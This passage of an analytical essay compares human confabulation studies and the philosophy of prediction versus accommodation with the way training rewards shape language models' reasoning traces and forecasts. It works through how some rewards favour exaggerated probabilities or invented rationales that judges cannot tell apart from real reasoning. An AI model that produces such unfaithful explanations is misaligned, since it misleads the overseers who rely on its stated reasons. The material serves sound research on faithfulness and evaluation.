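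The 2006 study looked for subtler signs by comparing 163 explanations given after unnoticed swaps with 228 ordinary ones, all from 80 new participants. The researchers counted hedges, pauses, laughter, pronouns and many other features. In the longer explanations, people used slightly fewer nouns and positive adjectives after a swap, but neither difference appeared in the 2005 data, and neither would be statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. By comparison, software trained to separate lies from true statements is right about 60–65% of the time.

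An unnoticed swap doesn't always produce a confabulation. Many participants gave reasons that would fit either face, such as nice eyes, and a few described the face they had originally picked. Some may have noticed the swap and politely kept quiet, although the interview gave them a chance to say so. But noticing one swap made people watch for the next, so the overall detection rate probably overstates how often an unsuspecting person would notice.

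A more charitable reading is that participants failed to check what they had been given and then reasoned sensibly from a false premise. *The right face at the wrong place* (Vogel, Hall and colleagues, 2024) reports the reverse error, in which people confidently rejected an outcome they wanted because they had reached it through the wrong action. They seem to have relied more on what they had done than on what they had got. If that also explains the card trick, participants' introspection may be less to blame than their attention. But the card-trick participants still took their reasons from the face in front of them and presented those reasons as memories of choosing.

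Johansson and colleagues mention a radical reading of their results, on which confabulation is normal and truthful reporting needs proof. The similarity between the two sets of explanations doesn't establish that, just as a good forgery's resemblance to a real signature doesn't show that most signatures are forged. The similarity is a reason not to judge whether an explanation is truthful by how it reads, but a rater who has only the text has nothing else to go on.

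### Does reward make people confabulate more?

Two influential theories hold that people give reasons largely for social purposes. Jonathan Haidt argued in 2001 that moral judgments usually come from quick intuitions, and that people reason afterwards, mainly to persuade others. He described interviews about a brother and sister who sleep together once, in secret and using contraception. Most people condemned them. When the interviewer pointed out that there would be no child and that nobody was hurt, many kept their verdict but admitted they couldn't explain it. Their admission is also evidence that people sometimes run out of reasons and don't invent new ones.

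Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber proposed in 2011 that reasoning evolved for argument. On their account, people are uncritical of the arguments they make for their own side but examine other people's more carefully. An audience therefore rewards convincing reasons but also weeds out some bad ones. Altay and Mercier (2020) extend this to rationalization, which they think people use to manage their reputations. They add that rationalizations affect behavior because peers hold people to account. For example, if Nina tells everyone she values quiet, she may have to turn down the next flat above a bar.

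These theories make it plausible that approval leads to confabulation. But the experiments on split-brain patients, stockings and swapped faces don't test this, because none of them varied how much people were rewarded for giving a good reason. The 2006 study by Johansson and colleagues came closest. To get longer explanations from some participants, the experimenter nodded, smiled, said "yes, yes" and asked what else they had thought of. Their explanations averaged 97 words, compared with 20 for the other participants. But the follow-up questions alone would lengthen answers, and the comparison doesn't show whether a larger share of the reasons was false.

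Nisbett and Wilson review experiments that varied how much pressure or reward people were given to write essays against their own opinions. Those who had been coerced or heavily bribed kept their opinions, while those given little inducement moved towards what they had written. Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell found that people whose opinions had moved in this way believed they had held the same view a week earlier. So a larger reward led to less rationalization, presumably because the money already explained why they had written the essay. But people were rewarded for writing the essay, not for explaining well why they wrote it.

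A direct test of whether reward increases confabulation would be easy to design. Researchers could repeat the card trick, pay half the participants according to how convincing a listener found their reasons, and count how often each half cited features that only the substituted face had. The human evidence supports the claim that people confabulate readily, but until someone reports such a result, the idea that reward makes them do it more remains a conjecture.

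### Cushman's defense of rationalization

Cushman (2020) accepts that people invent reasons for what they have done and then adopt them as their own, but argues in *Rationalization is rational* that this is useful. People act from habit, instinct and social norms as well as from reasoning. Experience, evolution and culture have shaped those habits, instincts and norms, so the actions they produce tend to reflect facts about the world that the person has never put into words. A person can recover some of these facts by asking what beliefs and desires would have made an action sensible, and can then use them in later reasoning. Cushman calls the resulting explanation a useful fiction, because the reasoning it describes never took place.

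Suppose a cook boils kidney beans hard for ten minutes because her mother did. When asked why, she says that undercooked beans would make people ill. That was not why she boiled them, but undercooked kidney beans do make people ill, and now that she has thought of this, she can work out that a slow cooker on a low setting is a bad idea. Her reasoning resembles inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program observes behavior and infers the goals that would explain it.

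The benefit of rationalizing an action depends on whether the action carried any information. Generations of cooks had good reason to boil beans, so a cook who follows the custom and then infers a reason for it may learn something true. But a shopper who chooses stockings because they are on the right, then decides she must have noticed a finer knit, forms a false belief about the stockings. Rationalizing gives people no built-in way to tell the two cases apart.

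Several commentators doubt that rationalization exists to provide this benefit. Altay and Mercier say that the available data do not show that it makes people reason or decide better. Thomas and Sarnecka point out that rationalization can help people by making their beliefs less accurate. For example, someone who persuades herself that the job she turned down was dreadful may work more happily in the one she took. Stafford, in *Evidence for the rationalisation phenomenon is exaggerated*, questions the evidence that Cushman starts from. These objections do not refute the weaker claim that an invented reason can be true and useful, which the bean example is enough to establish.

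### From people to trained models

The human evidence applies most directly to arrangement (d), in which a judge rewards how an explanation looks. People gave fluent, specific and confident reasons that had not caused their choices, and neither raters nor word counts could reliably distinguish these from genuine reasons. A judge who scores only the text would reward both equally. This supports premise 3 here, if models can produce such explanations too.

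It applies less well to arrangement (a), because the shoppers and the people holding photographs explained themselves after choosing, whereas a reasoning trace comes before the answer and can influence it. In this respect, the trace is more like thinking aloud while solving a problem. Nisbett and Wilson limited their conclusion to questions asked seconds or minutes after a response, and acknowledged that people interrupted in mid-thought and coached in introspection might do better.

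"Confabulation" also fits models poorly, because it requires a sincere speaker and nobody has established whether a model believes what it writes. Post-hoc rationalization requires no belief, so researchers can test for it without settling that question. Nisbett and Wilson's standard also applies to models. If a second model, shown only the question and answer, writes the same explanation as the first, the first model's explanation is no evidence that it has special knowledge of how it reached the answer.

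None of these experiments trained participants by repeatedly reinforcing successful explanations, so the human evidence can't confirm premise 2. Cushman's argument suggests that such training might even do some good. A model rewarded for accuracy on thousands of questions is in a position somewhat like the cook's, so the reasons it invents for its answers might capture something true about the subject. A reason invented to fit a single result, such as Korda's defeat, is more likely to resemble the finer knit.

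## When fitting a known outcome counts as evidence

A reason that someone invents after the fact may still be true, as the cook's was. Philosophers of science have long asked how much its fit with the facts counts in its favor. In *State of the field*, Douglas and Magnus compare three scientists. The first makes a prediction from her theory, tests it and is right. The second collects evidence and then changes her theory to fit it. The third does the same in secret, then publicly "predicts" what she has already found and finds it again. Most people would call the third scientist dishonest, but if it doesn't matter whether the theory or the evidence came first, her lie has no bearing on how well the evidence supports her theory.

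### Prediction, accommodation and predictivism

In the usual terminology, a theory accommodates a fact if its author designed it to fit that fact. It predicts the fact if it fits without having been designed to, so a theory can predict a fact that was already known. Astronomers knew about the slow shift in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein published general relativity. Dellsén (2025) explains in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction* that philosophers often count the shift as a prediction anyway, because it seems to have played no part in how Einstein built the theory.

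Predictivism is the view that a fact supports a theory more strongly when the theory predicted it than when the theory accommodated it. Maher (1988), in *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*, counts Leibniz, Huygens and Popper among its supporters. Strong predictivists hold that prediction is better in itself, while weak predictivists hold that it is better only as a sign of something else, such as a theorist with a reliable method. A few philosophers have claimed that accommodated facts give a theory no support at all.

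A hypothesis can be well supported by the data it was built to fit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) gives an example by Colin Howson, in which someone draws tickets from an urn, putting each one back. If 300 of 1,000 draws are black, the hypothesis that about 30% of the tickets are black fits the draws by design, but it is also very well supported and will predict the next thousand draws well. This works because we already know how such draws behave and have only one number to estimate.

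Few philosophers defend strong predictivism, because it is hard to see why a theory's origin should matter once everyone can inspect the theory and the evidence. The current debate is about what a successful prediction indicates about a theory.

### Overfitting

Suppose a gardener measures a seedling on five days and reads 3, 4, 5, 9 and 10 centimeters. The plant actually grows 2 centimeters a day, from 2 to 10, and some of her readings are a centimeter off. The best straight line through the readings predicts 11.9 centimeters on the sixth day, close to the true height of 12. A fourth-degree polynomial, which has five adjustable numbers, can pass through every reading exactly, but it predicts −7 centimeters on the sixth day. The polynomial overfits, which means it matches the errors in the data as well as the growth.

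Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, suggest that accommodation is a bad method only when it includes no safeguard against this. One safeguard is the Akaike information criterion, which estimates how accurately a family of curves will predict new data:

log Pr(data | best-fitting curve in the family) − k,

where k is the number of adjustable numbers and a higher score is better. If the gardener's errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 centimeter, the polynomial's perfect fit raises the first term by 1.35 compared with the line. Its three extra adjustable numbers cost 3, so the line wins.

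Hitchcock and Sober apply this to two imaginary scientists. Penny Predictor proposes a theory based on some of the data and correctly predicts the rest, while Annie Accommodator sees all the data before proposing hers. If we can compute scores for both theories, Penny's successful prediction adds no further evidence. If we don't know what the theories are or how the scientists built them, Penny's success is evidence that she didn't overfit, and we have no such evidence about Annie. Some accommodation is also harmless. If Marsha measures her desk at 150 centimeters and concludes that it is between 149 and 151 centimeters wide, her conclusion is no less trustworthy than if she had guessed the width first.

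An exact fit doesn't always ruin prediction either. *What is overfitting* (2021) discusses "benign" cases, where a model fits noisy data exactly and still generalizes well. The Akaike criterion also rests on assumptions that it can't be used to test. More importantly, Douglas and Magnus point out that no such formula exists for explanations and theories. Nobody can count the adjustable numbers in an explanation like "the heat and his nerves got to him". This makes success on new cases hard to replace as a check on explanations in prose.

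### Prediction as a sign of skill

Maher's own defense of predictivism uses a coin. One person watches 99 tosses that show no pattern, recites them, and adds that the hundredth will be heads. Another person writes down all 100 results in advance, ending with heads, and gets the first 99 right. Both now have the same theory and the same evidence, but almost anyone would trust the second person's prediction of the hundredth toss more. Someone guessing would get 99 tosses right about once in 6 × 10²⁹ attempts, so it is far more likely that the second person has some method, even if we can't imagine what it is.

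Roger White compares a theorist to an archer. Hitting the target is evidence of an archer's good aim, but a theorist who designs her theory to fit a fact will fit it however badly she aims at the truth.

Marc Lange objected that the order of events doesn't matter in Maher's example. If the 99 tosses strictly alternate between tails and heads, we trust both people about equally to predict the next one. On his account, a list with no pattern looks like a set of unrelated claims, and success in predicting it suggests that something connects them. In *Prediction and accommodation revisited*, John Worrall also denies that the order of theory and evidence matters in itself. In his view, using a fact to set an adjustable part of a theory supports that version of the theory only if the theory's core has independent support. For example, physicists can calculate the wavelength of sodium light from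 the bright and dark fringes it produces, but the calculation assumes that light is a wave and so does little to show that it is one.

Ordinary people somewhat favor explanations that predicted an outcome over those fitted to it afterwards. Strittmatter, Dewitt and Lagnado (2023), in *Do people prefer prediction over accommodation?*, told 101 people about two doctors who saw the same patient. One diagnosed an invented disease and correctly predicted which three of 20 routine tests would be positive. The other saw the test results before diagnosing a different invented disease. Participants rated the predicting doctor as more reliable. They also thought that doctor's diagnosis was more likely, although this difference was significant on only one of two statistical tests. When they explained how likely they thought each diagnosis was, 29 favored the one that predicted the results, 13 favored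 the one made after seeing them, and 59 favored neither, often because both doctors had the same evidence.

### The case for accommodation

John Stuart Mill thought successful predictions were good for impressing "the ignorant vulgar". John Maynard Keynes explained their appeal by arguing that people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the evidence usually have some other reason for it, and that this reason strengthens the hypothesis. A guess made without such a reason gains nothing from having come first. This counts against strong predictivism, but a weak predictivist can accept most of it and still treat an early hypothesis as a sign that its author had other reasons.

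Dellsén argues that, other things being equal, we should be more confident in data that a hypothesis was formed to accommodate than in data it predicted. Scientists who have announced a prediction have a motive to invent or trim data so that it comes true, whereas those who form their hypothesis after seeing the data can change it to fit. Dellsén cites an analysis of surveys in which 2% of scientists admitted to fabricating, falsifying or modifying data, and 14% said they knew of colleagues who had.

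The next step uses a rule for updating on uncertain data, called Jeffrey conditionalization. If H is the hypothesis and D is the claim that the data are accurate, then

new P(H) = P(H | D) × new P(D) + P(H | not D) × new P(not D).

Suppose a hypothesis H has a probability of 0.8 if the data are accurate and 0.3 if they aren't. Its overall probability is 0.79 if we are 98% sure that accommodated data are accurate, but 0.75 if we are only 90% sure that predicted data are. Dellsén proves that H is always more probable in the case where we trust the data more, as long as accurate data would support H and the two cases differ only in how far we trust the data.

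This argument is sound but narrow. The advantage of fitting a known outcome almost disappears when the evaluator collected the data personally, or when anyone can easily check them. Dellsén also accepts that prediction may have its own advantages, and thinks there is often no obvious way to tell which advantages are greater. Only the advantages of prediction remain for a tennis result, which the forecaster can't alter and anyone can look up.

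### What a correct call is worth

Bayes' theorem shows how much a record of success says about skill. The odds that someone is skilled, after we see the evidence, equal the earlier odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio:

Pr(evidence | skilled) / Pr(evidence | unskilled).

Suppose a commentator explains every tennis match after it ends. He blames the heat if Korda loses in Melbourne, and if Korda wins, he says that Korda is used to the heat because he comes from Florida. The commentator is certain to produce an explanation that fits, whether or not he understands tennis. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1/1 = 1, and his listeners have no reason to think him more skilled than before. Even a hundred such explanations would leave the odds that he is skilled unchanged. Popper made a similar complaint about Freudian psychoanalysis, which he thought could explain any behavior.

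Now suppose a forecaster names winners in advance, the matches are independent, and a skilled forecaster is right 70% of the time and an unskilled one 50%. Each correct call multiplies the odds of skill by 0.7/0.5 = 1.4, and each wrong call multiplies them by 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. Ten correct calls in a row multiply the odds by 1.4¹⁰, or about 29. Seven out of ten, the average for a skilled forecaster, multiplies them by only 2.3, but 70 out of 100 multiplies them by about 3,700.

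Even a ratio of 29 can mislead if we notice only the winners. Eric Barnes made this point about Maher's coin by imagining a community of people who predict tosses, where someone with a perfect record looks more like a lottery winner. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 forecasters are skilled. On average, about one of the 990 unskilled forecasters will get ten calls right by luck, compared with only 0.28 of the skilled ones. A forecaster with a perfect record then has about a 23% chance of being skilled.

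### Applying this to the four arrangements

A good fit is most informative when the author fixed the explanation before learning the outcome, the explanation ruled out some outcomes or made them less likely, and there are many cases, with the failures counted too. A good fit can also support an explanation written afterwards if the subject leaves its author little freedom, as in Howson's urn. Premise 1 therefore holds for loose explanations of single events, such as Korda's defeat, but not for fitting explanations in general.

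Arrangement (a), in which the model doesn't know the outcome and only the answer counts, can meet all these conditions. In mathematics, one correct answer may be enough to show some skill. If the answer could be any whole number from 0 to 999, a blind guess is right once in a thousand times. A single forecast shows far less. For example, Korda's defeat favors the headline-reader's 4% over the base rate's 8% by a ratio of only 0.96/0.92, or 1.04. Even if 4% were the true chance on every such question, it would take about 250 questions, on average, to reach a ratio of 29. This is evidence about the forecasts, and it bears on the written reasons only if different reasons would have led to different forecasts.

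Forecasting models may also fail the condition that the explanation came first, because they may have seen the outcome in training. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) model a leak as a shift towards the outcome from the forecast the model would otherwise have made. If the shift covers half the distance, the Brier score improves by 75% of what full knowledge of the outcome would give. A leak of that size about Korda's defeat would move a forecast of 8% to 4% and lower its Brier score from 0.0064 to 0.0016. The model's remark about flat headlines would then be a post-hoc rationalization. Zhang and Stadie prove that such leaks can't be distinguished from skill using forecasts and outcomes alone. An auditor also needs other evidence, such as results from a comparable model that could not have known the outcomes.

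*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) proposes splitting a model's rationale into separate claims, dating each one, and estimating how much it contributed to the forecast. This can expose a leak that appears in the rationale, but it could miss one if the model has memorized the result and writes only about headlines. A model can also infer the answer to a question whose wording contains no hint. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of a question about Queen Elizabeth II reaching 100. If a model has information that it is being tested in 2025, it can infer that the answer isn't yes, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026.

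Even without leaks, training changes what a good score means. The model wrote each trace before it was given the outcome, but the developers then used those outcomes to adjust the model. Pizzochero and Ratti (2026), in *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?*, conclude that most correct outputs of trained models are closer to accommodation than to prediction, even on new inputs, because these share patterns with the training data. They trained a network to find cancer in tissue images from one Dutch hospital. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.98 on new slides from that hospital and 0.94 on slides from another hospital that prepared and stained its slides differently. Only the second score shows that the network wasn't relying on the first hospital's staining.

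Their use of "accommodation" is unusually broad, since success on new questions of a familiar kind is still good evidence that a method works on that kind, though weak evidence about why it works. A forecasting model that had learned only to lower its probabilities for unlikely events would also do well on new questions about unlikely events. Questions on which that rule fails would be a better test of the model's reasoning.

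In arrangement (b), the writer fixes the trace in advance, but a judge who knows the outcome can choose afterwards which part to count as a success. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a study that compared so many infant experiences with so many later traits that some strong correlations were likely to appear by chance. A judge who searches a long trace for a remark that came true can also find a match by chance. If the trace mentions the heat, nerves, poor form and a hard draw, one of them will probably seem to explain the defeat. This selection problem would remain even if the judge had no hindsight bias. Setting the marking criteria before the outcome is known would reduce it.

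In arrangement (c), the writer knows the answer from the start, so an explanation that fits the answer isn't evidence that the writer could have found it. A reader who mistakes the explanation for the reasoning that led to the answer is in the same position as the secretive scientist's audience. The explanation may still be informative if the writer couldn't have explained a wrong answer equally well. Researchers could test this by giving the writer a wrong answer and comparing the two explanations. No writer can produce a sound proof of a false theorem, but an account of why Korda won would probably read as well as one of why he lost.

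Arrangement (d) doesn't have to involve a real outcome. The judge may see only an answer and a convincing explanation, and can't tell whether the explanation came before the answer or how many other explanations the writer would have been ready to give. By contrast, Strittmatter's participants knew which doctor had made a prediction.

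## What each kind of reward selects for

A training update uses only the text of a response and its score, so it can't depend on whether the answer or the reasons came first. According to Premise 2, rewarding fit therefore makes fitting explanations more frequent, whatever produced them. The formulas that turn scores into changes in a model support this for some rewards and contradict it for others. The examples below are calculations, not measurements. They assume that training follows the average over unlimited samples and that nothing about the outcome leaks into the prompt.

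### How a reward for the answer reaches the trace

Let x be the prompt, z the trace, y the answer or forecast, and o the outcome. The model writes z with probability p(z | x), then y with probability p(y | x, z), and earns a reward R(y, o) that doesn't mention z. Its average reward is

J = Σ p(o | x) p(z | x) p(y | x, z) R(y, o),

where the sum runs over every possible trace, answer and outcome. Training changes the model's weights in the direction that raises J fastest, written ∇J. The weights affect only p(z | x) and p(y | x, z). For any probability, ∇p = p ∇log p, so the product rule gives

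∇J = E[R(y, o) × (∇log p(z | x) + ∇log p(y | x, z))],

where E is the average over sampled traces, answers and outcomes. The first term changes how often the model writes each trace, and the second changes which answer follows it. The reward multiplies both, so it can change the trace without ever measuring it. *REAL* (2026) derives a similar split for models trained to act as judges.

Suppose a model starts from a base rate in 60% of its traces and from the mood of the headlines in the other 40%, and that one adjustable number, the log-odds of starting from the base rate, sets this split. The push towards the base rate is then 0.6 × 0.4 × (the average reward after a base-rate trace − the average reward after a headline trace). The push is 0.048 if those averages are 0.8 and 0.6, and zero if both are 0.7.

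### When the trace makes no difference

The second case holds in general. If y does not depend on z once x is given, every trace earns the same average reward, V. The trace term becomes

V × Σ p(z | x) ∇log p(z | x) = V × ∇Σ p(z | x) = V × ∇1 = 0,

because the probabilities of all possible traces always add up to 1. The reward then neither favors rationalization nor removes it. The same applies to the rest of a trace once the model has settled on its answer. If its third sentence commits it to 4% and nothing it writes afterwards would change that, the reward puts no average pressure on the reasons that follow.

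So premise 2 fails here as a claim about selection, but an update that makes a new answer more likely can still alter the traces, because the same weights produce the trace and the answer. If the weights that incline a model towards an answer also shape its reasons, the reasons may shift to fit the answer even though the reward never selected them.

Chance matters too, because real training uses few samples. If eight of 16 responses to a question are right, and eight of the 16 contain an irrelevant remark, the remark will be equally common among right and wrong responses in only 38% of such groups. In the other 62%, the update makes the remark more or less likely by chance. These changes cancel on average, but a particular training run may not get close to the average.

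*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a reward with no information can change a model a great deal. Mao and colleagues trained two versions of the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo-2, one from the end of its main training and one from slightly later, on identical responses with identical random rewards. The later version started at 13.5% accuracy on arithmetic word problems. Over 16 runs on each of two sets of responses, it gained an average of 4.5 percentage points with one set and 13.7 with the other, and its best run ended at 80%. The earlier version gained only 0.6 and 2.9 points. Mao and colleagues think that random updates sometimes strengthen abilities a model already has but seldom uses. They didn't measure faithfulness, so the experiment doesn't show how random rewards affect it.

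Many practical training methods also depart from the ideal formula by limiting, or "clipping", how much one update can raise a word's probability relative to its old value. With a limit of 20%, a word at 50% can rise to 60%, while a word at 1% can rise only to 1.2%. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) discusses the suggestion that clipping favors text the model was already likely to produce. That text might include its usual ways of justifying an answer. Researchers dispute whether clipping explains the gains from random rewards.

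### When the trace does matter

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, prove a result that seems to contradict premise 2. Let α be the chance of a right answer after a correct trace, β the chance after an incorrect one, and c the share of traces that are correct. With large groups of responses, a correct trace gets an average training signal of

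(1 − c)(α − β) / σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. An incorrect trace gets −c(α − β) / σ. Correct traces therefore become more common whenever α is greater than β.

Wen and colleagues assume that α is greater than β, because pretrained models have learned that sound reasoning tends to precede right answers. This is reasonable for a long calculation, but it excludes the case that worries critics, in which the model would give the same answer after any trace. In that case α equals β, and the reward no longer favors sound reasoning. The paper also uses "correct" to mean logically accurate and complete, which is not the same as faithful.

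They expect the gap between α and β to widen during training. But the answer term in the gradient could narrow the gap, because this term makes right answers more likely after every trace that preceded one, including bad traces. Once a model answers correctly after any trace, rewarding right answers no longer selects for better traces. Yu and colleagues found something like this in experiments on 40 puzzle tasks, where the measured influence of the trace on the answer fell in 19 tasks. On tasks where the final traces had little influence and gave no clear path to the answer, models trained to answer without a trace did about as well.

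*Native Reasoning Models* (2026) scores each trace by the probabilities the model then gives to the words of the known right answer. A trace that helps no more than the others gains no advantage. However, the score can't distinguish a trace that works out the answer from one that just states it.

### Luck and shared credit

The usual update credits every word in a response equally, even when the reward depends only on the final probability, as in *Future-as-Label*. Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026) object in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* that a lucky guess gets as much credit as careful reasoning. Under GRPO, the method DeepSeek used, the only right response in a group of 16 gets a signal of √15, or about 3.9, even if it was a guess, compared with 1 for each right response when eight are right.

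Wang and colleagues write the chance of success as

P(right) = r + (1 − r)g,

where r is the chance of reaching the answer by reasoning and g is the chance of getting it some other way. On a question with four options, g is about 1/4 for a random guess. If r is 0.1, only 31% of right answers come from reasoning. They also classify 56% of a standard set of mathematics problems as having a limited range of answers, but that overstates the problem. For about two-fifths of these, the answer can be any whole number from −100 to 100, and a random guess succeeds about once in 200 attempts.

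More importantly, a method that succeeds more often earns more credit on average, even if every success earns the same credit. Suppose a model reasons in half of its traces and is right 80% of the time, and in the other half guesses among four options and is right 25% of the time. The mean reward is 0.525. After subtracting it, reasoning earns an average of +0.275 and guessing −0.275, so guessing becomes rarer even though training reinforces every lucky guess. If the question is a noisy yes-or-no forecast on which reasoning succeeds 55% of the time and guessing 50%, the averages are only +0.025 and −0.025. Luck therefore slows the shift toward better methods but doesn't reverse it.

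Wang and colleagues also changed the formula so that the credit for a right answer no longer depends on how many other answers in its group are right. A model with half a billion parameters then averaged 36.6% on eight mathematics benchmarks, compared with 34.2% under GRPO. This suggests that the old weighting reduced accuracy somewhat, but accuracy alone can't show whether the model had been learning to guess.

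### Ranking forecasts by distance

So far, a better method has meant a higher average reward. Ranking forecasts by their distance from the outcome breaks that link. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.7, and a model makes one forecast of 0.7 and another of 0.9. If the event happens, the distances are 0.3 and 0.1, so 0.9 wins. If it doesn't, they are 0.7 and 0.9, so 0.7 wins. The exaggerated forecast therefore wins 70% of the comparisons. Yet its expected Brier score is

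0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25,

while the accurate forecast's is

0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21.

Lower is better, so the worse forecast usually wins. By the same argument, the higher of any two forecasts of this event wins 70% of the time, even if it is 1. The rankings can show only whether an event's probability is above or below one half.

Organizers of forecasting contests have the same problem. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, describe two forecasters who think an event has an 80% and a 90% chance of happening. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. She can raise her chance of winning to 80% by reporting a probability above 90%. The winner of a 2017 contest on American college basketball modeled what his rivals were likely to submit, then searched for the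 entry most likely to finish in the top five.

Turtel and colleagues trained on rankings of this kind and note that the Brier score's squared error penalizes overconfidence. But the ranking loses that penalty, because squaring two distances doesn't change which is smaller. DPO can then amplify the preference. They set β, which controls how strongly training holds the model to its original behavior, to 0.1. At that setting, the ideal solution for our two forecasts multiplies the odds of writing 0.9 rather than 0.7 by (7/3)¹⁰, or about 4,800.

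Real training stops far short of this ideal, and a push towards the extremes can help a model that starts out too cautious. If the model forecasts 0.6 when the true chance is 0.7, the ranking at first moves its forecast towards 0.7. This may be part of why their models improved, with many more very good forecasts and slightly more very bad ones. When a bold number is rewarded, so is the trace that led to it, as with the headline-reader's account of Korda.

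### Scores that keep the margin

A scoring rule is strictly proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting the true probability. If q is the true probability, the expected Brier score is

q(1 − y)² + (1 − q)y² = (y − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last part is due to chance, which no forecast can remove, and the first is zero only when y = q. The logarithmic score, which is log y if the event happens and log(1 − y) if it doesn't, is also strictly proper. Plain distance isn't strictly proper, so keeping the margin of victory isn't enough by itself. The table shows the signal that a forecast of 0.9 receives when training compares it with a forecast of 0.7 in a group of two. If the average signal is positive, training makes the model more likely to forecast 0.9.

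| Training signal | Event happens (70%) | Event doesn't happen (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win or loss by distance | +1 | −1 | +0.40 |
| Distance, minus the pair's mean | +0.10 | −0.10 | +0.04 |
| Brier score, minus the pair's mean | +0.04 | −0.16 | −0.02 |
| Logarithmic score, minus the pair's mean | +0.13 | −0.55 | −0.08 |
| Brier score, minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation | +1 | −1 | +0.40 |

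All proper scoring rules have the same ideal forecast, but they penalize particular mistakes by different amounts. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compared five of them as training rewards and found that the resulting models had different strengths.

*AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang et al., 2026) proves that, under a proper score and without leaks, a forecasting model can lose expected reward only by failing to find relevant evidence or by reporting the wrong probability given the evidence it found. Two models that find the same articles and give the same forecasts therefore earn the same reward, even if one of them makes up reasons that played no part in its forecasts. Proper scoring corrects the incentive to exaggerate but does not refute premise 3.

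### Dividing by the spread

The last row of the table shows that normalizing rewards can undo the benefit of a proper score. In a group of two, subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives +1 and −1 however large the margin, which turns the Brier score back into a ranking.

Larger groups keep some of the margin, but a bias remains. Ye and colleagues show that normalizing has the same effect as replacing the true probability with a false target. For a yes-or-no event with probability q, the target is

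(q / σ₁) / (q / σ₁ + (1 − q) / σ₀),

where σ₁ and σ₀ are the standard deviations of the group's rewards if the event does and doesn't happen. Suppose the forecasts cluster around the correct value, 0.7. Under the Brier score, small differences between them matter more if the event fails to happen, and σ₀ is about 1.4/0.6 times σ₁. The target becomes 0.84. Once the forecasts have moved there, the target is 0.93, and it keeps rising until they reach the limit. Subtracting the mean alone causes no such bias. Witkowski and colleagues describe the same contrast in contests, where subtracting the other forecasters' average score preserves honesty but dividing by the total score does not.

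Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, tested this with the logarithmic score. They simulated 10,000 questions in 20 categories, each with its own true probability. The model trained with normalization forecast 1%, the lowest value available, for categories with a true probability below one half, and 99%, the highest, for those above. The average gap between its forecasts and the actual frequencies was 0.24, compared with 0.002 for the model trained without normalization. Both models picked the more likely answer equally often, so measuring only accuracy would not have revealed the failure. A language model predicting the results of gene experiments showed the same pattern, as did one trained by Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*.

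Dividing by the standard deviation is less harmful in mathematics, where the right answer to a problem doesn't vary, so the division changes how much weight the problem gets but not which responses benefit. In forecasting, the same division rewards exaggerated probabilities, and a model might also learn to write more confident reasons to go with them. Bereket and Leskovec also warn that well-calibrated forecasts don't show that a model reasoned carefully about uncertainty in its trace.

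### A judge who knows the outcome

An outcome-aware judge adds a score F(z, o) for how well the trace fits what happened. The trace term is then

E[F(z, o) ∇log p(z | x)].

F depends on the trace itself, so it puts pressure on the reasons even if they made no difference to the answer. Premise 2 therefore holds in arrangement (b). The model still writes the trace before it knows the outcome, so training favors traces with the highest expected fit.

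Suppose a parliament has a 70% chance of passing its budget. In one trace, the model writes that the coalition has the votes and the budget will pass. The judge gives this trace 1 if the budget passes and 0 if it fails, for an average of 0.7. In another, the model writes that the coalition is under strain but has strong reasons to hold together, and that the last days will be decisive. This trace seems perceptive whether or not the budget passes, so it gets 0.8 either way. The vague trace therefore earns a higher average reward, though it would earn less than the definite one if the budget had a 90% chance of passing.

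The result also depends on how training uses the scores. The committed trace outscores the vague one, 1 to 0.8, whenever the budget passes, so it wins 70% of direct comparisons. Training on preference pairs would favor it. Dividing by the standard deviation would too, because in any group containing only these two kinds of trace, the gap between them becomes equally large whether or not the budget passes. If the judge's scores behave as in this example, experiments should find that training on average scores makes traces vaguer, while training on rankings makes them more assertive.

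A judge that gives every trace the same rating has neither effect. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) proves that such a judge does not affect the ranking of traces, which then depends only on whether their answers succeed.

Vagueness need not be the best strategy if the judge scores definite claims. *ElicitationGPT* (2024) uses a language model to turn a text into answers to specific questions, then applies a proper scoring rule to those answers. Suppose such a system converts the vague budget trace to a probability of 0.5 and the committed one to 1. If the score is 1 minus the Brier score, the vague trace averages 0.75 and the committed one 0.70, while a trace that clearly states a 70% probability averages 0.79. The follow-up paper *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules* (2025) notes that the full guarantee requires the language model to read the text perfectly.

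The judge also has to choose its questions without regard to the outcome. If it asks only about developments that occurred, a model scores best by predicting every development with certainty. Even a well-designed score measures only the accuracy of a trace's claims about the world, and a model can make accurate claims that had no influence on its forecast.

### Writing after the outcome

In arrangement (c), the writer already has the outcome, so the trace term becomes

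E[F(z, o) ∇log p(z | x, o)].

The model no longer has to do well on average over outcomes it can't foresee. Whether the budget passed or failed, the model can argue that the result was bound to happen and score 1 every time. The vague trace scores 0.8, so it now loses under every method of using the scores. Training should therefore produce confident and specific explanations. Arrangement (d) has a similar formula, with the model's own answer y in place of o, and the model can always fit its reasons to an answer it chose.

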